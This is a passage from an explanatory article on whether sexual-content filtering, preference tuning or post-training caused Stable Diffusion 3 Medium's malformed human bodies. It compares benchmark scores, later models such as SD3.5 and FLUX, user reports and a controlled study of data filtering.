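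Stability AI's researchers, however, found that adding synthetic captions improved results. They trained two small models, one on original captions only and one on a mixture of original and synthetic captions. The mixture raised the overall score on GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture matches its prompt, from 43% to 50%. The success rate for placing objects correctly rose from 6.5% to 18%. Web captions often leave out details of the scene, so the synthetic ones probably mentioned posture more often. The paper doesn't report testing either model on people in difficult poses.

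### Preference tuning

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of images to favour the one that people preferred. Esser and colleagues applied it to the 2-billion-parameter model for 4,000 training steps and to the 8-billion-parameter model for 2,000. When people compared images made before and after this tuning, using 128 prompts, they preferred the tuned models for general quality and for following the prompt.

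DPO could still have made the model worse at drawing bodies. If the preferred images were mostly polished, upright portraits, tuning could have pushed the model towards those and made it worse at everything else. The 30 million attractive images that Stability AI used in post-training could have had the same effect. In j4k3's thread, another user called the model "more over-cooked than half-baked". There is a small hint of such a trade-off in the 8-billion-parameter model's scores. DPO raised its overall GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.71, but its score for placing objects fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

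People comparing two pictures are likely to reject the one with three arms, so preference data should normally improve anatomy. If preference tuning did damage SD3 Medium's anatomy, either the pairs must have hardly covered the affected poses, or Stability AI must have tuned the released model much harder than the paper describes. The company has disclosed only the total size of the model's preference data, 3 million images.

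### Why the company's tests could miss the fault

A company that tested SD3 Medium with the methods in the paper could easily have thought it was better than SDXL. These are the GenEval scores that Esser and colleagues report, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | SDXL | SD3, 2 billion parameters | SD3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
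| Counting | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Colours | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Position | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The smaller SD3 model beats SDXL overall because it is better at counting, placing objects and giving each object the right colour. These tasks don't test whether a body is correctly formed, so a woman with three legs would probably still count as one person, in the right place and wearing the right colour of dress. The 2-billion-parameter model in the table also worked at 512 by 512 pixels, and the paper doesn't mark it as having had DPO, so the score may not hold for the weights users downloaded.

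The other tests that Stability AI describes had different aims. The model card mentions red teaming for severe harms such as child sexual abuse material, extreme violence and non-consensual nudity. A tester checking whether a prompt produces nudity could mark a deformed but clothed figure as a pass. comfyanonymous told Latent Space that even developers judge image models partly by "vibes". Such informal checks might have caught the problem, but only if somebody happened to try the right prompts.

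### Comparisons with the hosted SD3 model

Some users compared SD3 Medium with the hosted SD3 model, which Stability AI had been selling access to before it released the weights. In the thread that j4k3 started, a user named Fubarberry posted pictures from both models for the same prompt and called the hosted results "dramatically better". Fubarberry first attributed the difference to size, since the company hadn't released the largest model, but also mentioned the popular theory that Stability AI had censored the smaller one. j4k3 replied that the hosted model was probably a fine-tune, and that SD3 Medium behaved like any other base model.

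The pictures can't show which of them was right. The hosted model may have had four times as many parameters, but Stability AI could also have given it different training images, longer tuning or better settings. Even the hosted model's size is uncertain in any one comparison, because Stability AI offered SD3 Medium through the same paid interface after the launch. To isolate the effect of size, someone would have to count malformed bodies from models of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters with the same training data and tuning. Esser and colleagues had trained models of several sizes under nearly identical conditions for their paper, but they published no such count.

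## What Stable Diffusion 3.5, other models and controlled training show

Other image models offer a rough check on whether filtering explains the malformed bodies, although any two models differ in much more than their filters. A filtered model that draws people well would show that removing sexual images from the training data doesn't always spoil bodies. An unfiltered model that fuses people's limbs would show that training on nudity isn't enough to prevent the fault. Training the same model several times and changing only the data is a cleaner test of whether removing unsafe images lowers quality. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *No Safe Dose*.

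### What changed in Stable Diffusion 3.5

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October 2024. In *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, the company said that SD3 Medium "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations" and that it had chosen to develop a better version instead of making a quick fix.

PetaPixel interpreted the picture of a woman lying on grass as a tongue-in-cheek reply to the mockery. The picture is poor evidence that the problem was fixed, because Stability AI chose it and even a model that usually fails can produce one good picture. At first, only the larger models were available. Large has 8.1 billion parameters, and Large Turbo is a faster version that needs only 4 steps per picture. Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters and is the closest match for SD3 Medium, followed on 29 October.

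Most of what is known about the new Medium model comes from its model card, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium*.

| | SD3 Medium | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Attention | Across text and image together | The same, plus extra attention within the image in the early layers |
| Rescaled queries and keys | In the research paper, unconfirmed for the released weights | Yes |
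| Training sizes, in pixels per side | 256, then larger | 256, 512, 768, 1024 and 1440 |
| Training data | Synthetic and filtered public images, 1 billion in pretraining | Synthetic and filtered public images, number not given |
| Threshold of the sexual-content filter | Not published | Not published |

Several of these changes could have improved bodies. The extra attention lets the model relate patches of the picture to one another separately from the text, and Stability AI says this makes images more coherent. (The card lists it in the first 12 layers in one place and the first 13 in another.) The last training stage also mixed images of different sizes, which may have helped the model with wide pictures of people lying down. Neither the announcement nor the card mentions adding pictures of the rare poses that the company had blamed in July.

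Stability AI also accepted more variation between pictures from the same prompt to keep a broader range of knowledge and styles in the 3.5 models. That could mean it tuned them less towards a preferred look, which would fit the theory that it had over-tuned SD3 Medium. But the company doesn't describe its post-training for 3.5.

The card recommends a technique called Skip Layer Guidance for better structure and anatomy. The software makes an extra estimate with some of the network's layers switched off, then steers the picture away from that estimate. The recommendation suggests that the new Medium model still had some trouble with bodies. It also complicates comparisons, because a user who follows it is testing the technique as well as the model.

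### Whether Stability AI kept filtering

Stability AI almost certainly kept filtering sexual images out of the training data for 3.5. The card for 3.5 Medium mentions "filtered data sets" under the heading of harmful content, but doesn't name the categories. Stability AI's *Stable Safety*, a general policy page, says that the company removes unsafe images from the training data of every Stable Diffusion version it develops alone. The company is clearest in its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, a period that includes the release of 3.5, where it writes that it filters training data with in-house and open-source NSFW classifiers and doesn't collect data from adult websites.

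The improvement in 3.5 is therefore evidence against the idea that any filter for sexual content ruins pictures of people. But the filter used for SD3 Medium could still have caused its malformed bodies. For 3.5, Stability AI could have raised the filter's threshold, as it did for Stable Diffusion 2.1, or switched to a classifier with fewer false positives. The company also changed the network's size, attention layers and training stages, and perhaps the training images, so outsiders can't tell which change led to the improvement.

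The transparency report also makes a rival explanation more plausible, which is that safety changes made after pretraining caused the malformed bodies. Stability AI says that before releasing a model it uses fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs", small sets of added parameters that change a model's behaviour. The reporting period includes SD3 Medium's release, so the company may well have altered that model in this way. It doesn't say which models it altered, though, or whether it checked afterwards how well they drew human bodies.

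### Black Forest Labs and FLUX

Former Stability AI researchers founded Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser, Sumith Kulal and many of the other people who wrote the Stable Diffusion 3 paper are also listed as authors on Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, the model card for a 12-billion-parameter image-editing model. They knew the Stable Diffusion 3 training process well, and their new company still filtered its pretraining data for "multiple categories" of NSFW content, according to the card.

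Black Forest Labs is more specific about FLUX.2, a later family of models. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes removing several categories of nude and pornographic material before pretraining, then repeatedly fine-tuning the models to suppress unwanted concepts. In tests with nearly 4,000 prompts, the fine-tuning reduced the number of successful attempts to produce abusive images by 77% to 98%. For FLUX 3, the company's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports more than 1 billion training images in total and calls the image datasets "safety-filtered", without saying whether the filtering removed nudity.

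Black Forest Labs says that its models still rank among the most capable, and cites ratings of general performance. If so, neither filtering nor safety tuning has to ruin an image model. But general ratings don't measure anatomy, the company has an interest in showing that safety measures don't make its models worse, and it publishes no thresholds. Its models are also bigger than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Even the smallest FLUX.2 models, called klein, have 4 billion parameters, and the company made them by compressing larger ones. A filter might do more harm to a 2-billion-parameter model trained directly on the data.

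### Malformed bodies from bigASP 3

bigASP 3 is a fine-tune of the 9-billion-parameter klein model. In 2026 bbbla, in *Recurring bigasp flesh monstrosities*, a discussion on Hugging Face, called it "extremely uncensored" but reported malformed bodies. They were much rarer than in earlier bigASP models based on SDXL, but bbbla hadn't seen them in other developers' models. Another user hadn't had the problem, and recommended at least 30 steps per picture and an add-on extracted from klein.

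The developer of bigASP doesn't describe the training images in this discussion. Black Forest Labs had filtered nudity from klein's data and then suppressed it further, so a fine-tune that generates it freely was probably trained on adult images. If so, training on nudity doesn't guarantee well-formed bodies, which counts against a simple version of the filtering explanation, in which adding pornography would be enough to fix the anatomy. It doesn't show that SD3 Medium would have been just as bad without its filter.

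The developer's best guess was that the training images weren't the cause. The developer thought a model trying to learn every possible picture will sometimes make weak predictions partway through generating one, and one mistake then leads to another. Training on a small, carefully chosen set of images can keep the model to things it draws well but make its pictures less varied. The developer preferred reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures and training rewards the good ones, but hadn't yet applied it to bigASP 3. Earlier bigASP models had no post-training.

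SD3 Medium had plenty of post-training, so a complete lack of it can't explain the model's failures. The developer was also defending the model's dataset and offered no test of the theory.

### Measured rates of malformed bodies

Researchers have begun to count malformed bodies instead of relying on users' examples. *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained on 4,700 AI-generated pictures of people in which three annotators had marked extra, missing, deformed and fused body parts. The program found distortions in nearly 50% of the pictures that four popular image models made from 500 prompts about people.

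That figure may be much too high. On a test set of 400 pictures, the program caught 94.5% of the distorted ones, and 83% of the pictures it flagged were distorted. If 28% of the test set was undistorted, as in the whole collection, it held 288 distorted pictures and 112 undistorted ones. The program then correctly flagged about 272 pictures and wrongly flagged about 56, which is half of the undistorted ones. Even so, image models clearly still had problems with bodies well after the launch of SD3 Medium. A combined figure for four models can't show whether filtering contributed.

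Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, built another test, with 500 prompts divided equally among five kinds of difficulty, such as hand gestures and full-body poses. Google's Gemini-3-Pro model passes or fails each picture, and it agreed with human judges in 82% of cases. The researchers found that their base models, SDXL and FLUX.1 [dev], still struggled with complex anatomy. They didn't use Stable Diffusion 3.5 or SD3 Medium as a base model, so their test can't show how much 3.5 improved on SD3 Medium.

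Li and colleagues show that post-training can improve bodies without any change to the pretraining data. They generated pictures with plausible anatomy, using a FLUX model and a skeleton to fix the pose, then made a copy of each with a local error. Training on more than 10,000 such pairs reduced anatomical errors in both models. Ordinary preference data is less precise, because two pictures may differ in lighting, style and composition as well as anatomy, and people may choose the one with the worse hand. SD3 Medium may therefore have learned less about bodies from Stability AI's 3 million preference images than one would expect from so many.

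### The controlled experiment

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether unsafe training images make a model produce unsafe pictures. They used a 1.2-billion-parameter model that, like Stable Diffusion 3, learns from straight-line mixtures of image and noise. They trained every version with the same architecture and settings for 100,000 steps on 512-by-512-pixel images, changing only which images were in the training set.

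The full dataset held 7.94 million images. A classifier called LlavaGuard labeled 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, unsafe. The researchers trained one model on the full dataset and another on only the safe images. For two more models, they repeated unsafe images to raise their share of the data to 5% and 9.6%. Each model generated images for 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were written to elicit unsafe ones.

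They also generated 30,000 pictures per model from the captions of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and measured quality in three main ways. The first was FID, which Esser and colleagues had also used. It compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated pictures ($g$) and real ones ($r$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

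Here $\mu$ is the average of the features and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. A lower FID is better. CLIPScore measures how closely a picture matches its caption, and ImageReward uses a network trained on people's rankings to predict which pictures people would prefer. Higher scores are better for both.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
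| 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | −1.189 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 |

Filtering made the model safer only for prompts meant to provoke unsafe images. With harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images. FID and CLIPScore hardly changed, and Friedrich and colleagues concluded that filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. This is the best evidence that removing unsafe images doesn't damage a model overall.

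It is much weaker evidence about bodies, because none of the three measures checks anatomy. CLIPScore would probably miss a third leg, for the same reason as GenEval. FID can miss even large changes. A model trained on only 100,000 images had a better FID (26.5) than the one trained on all 7.94 million, although its pictures were much less varied by another measure. ImageReward is the most likely to react to a malformed body, and the filtered model had the lowest ImageReward score of the seven in the main experiment. The difference is small, though, and almost disappeared with other text encoders.

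The filter also removed few sexual images. About 42% of the unsafe images, roughly 40,000 pictures or 0.5% of the collection, contained nudity or sexual content, and almost as many contained weapons or substance abuse. Removing so few images can't show what happens when a developer deletes a large share of the pictures of one pose.

All the images in the main experiment came from other AI models, mostly FLUX, so the new model learned about bodies from the output of models that could already draw them. Stability AI filtered both public and synthetic images, and its filter may have removed examples that the rest of its data couldn't replace.

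A later version of the study includes a test much closer to the filtering suspected in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four of their classifiers labelled safe, which removed another 1.15 million, or 14.7% of those that had passed the first filter. For 93% of the removed images, only one of the three additional classifiers had flagged the image, so many were probably false positives. Unsafe outputs fell to 13.6%. The researchers also trained a model on 1.49 million filtered photographs from the web, and 23.1% of its outputs were unsafe. They report no quality scores for either model and did not train a model on the unfiltered photographs for comparison.

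Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the safety result. The researchers trained five models on the full collection and five on the filtered one, with different random starting points. Average rates of unsafe outputs ranged from 21.6% to 22.0% for the models trained on the full collection and from 14.5% to 19.3% for those trained on the filtered one. These ranges may be slightly off, because the first row and first column are identical in both sets of results, probably through a copying error. The researchers didn't report repeated measurements of FID, CLIPScore or ImageReward, so the small differences in quality may be due to chance, and chance could also hide a small loss of quality.

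Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which filters its own models and supplied some of the study's computing power. This calls for some caution about the claim that filtering has no drawbacks, but his co-authors work at universities and a public research institute, and the team offers other researchers access to the trained models and generated images. Other work has found that filters can have side effects. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that after pictures of children were removed from their training data, models also had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and drawing young women when prompted with "woman" or "mother".

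The experiment also showed how much post-training can change a model. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered model on about 3,100 attractive images, all of which their classifiers labelled safe, and its rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. When they gave a version with a different text encoder the same 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, its pictures broke down into visual artefacts. Fine-tuning can therefore ruin a model without any change to its pretraining data. However, that schedule repeated each image about 1,600 times, and Stability AI had 30 million images for its own fine-tuning.
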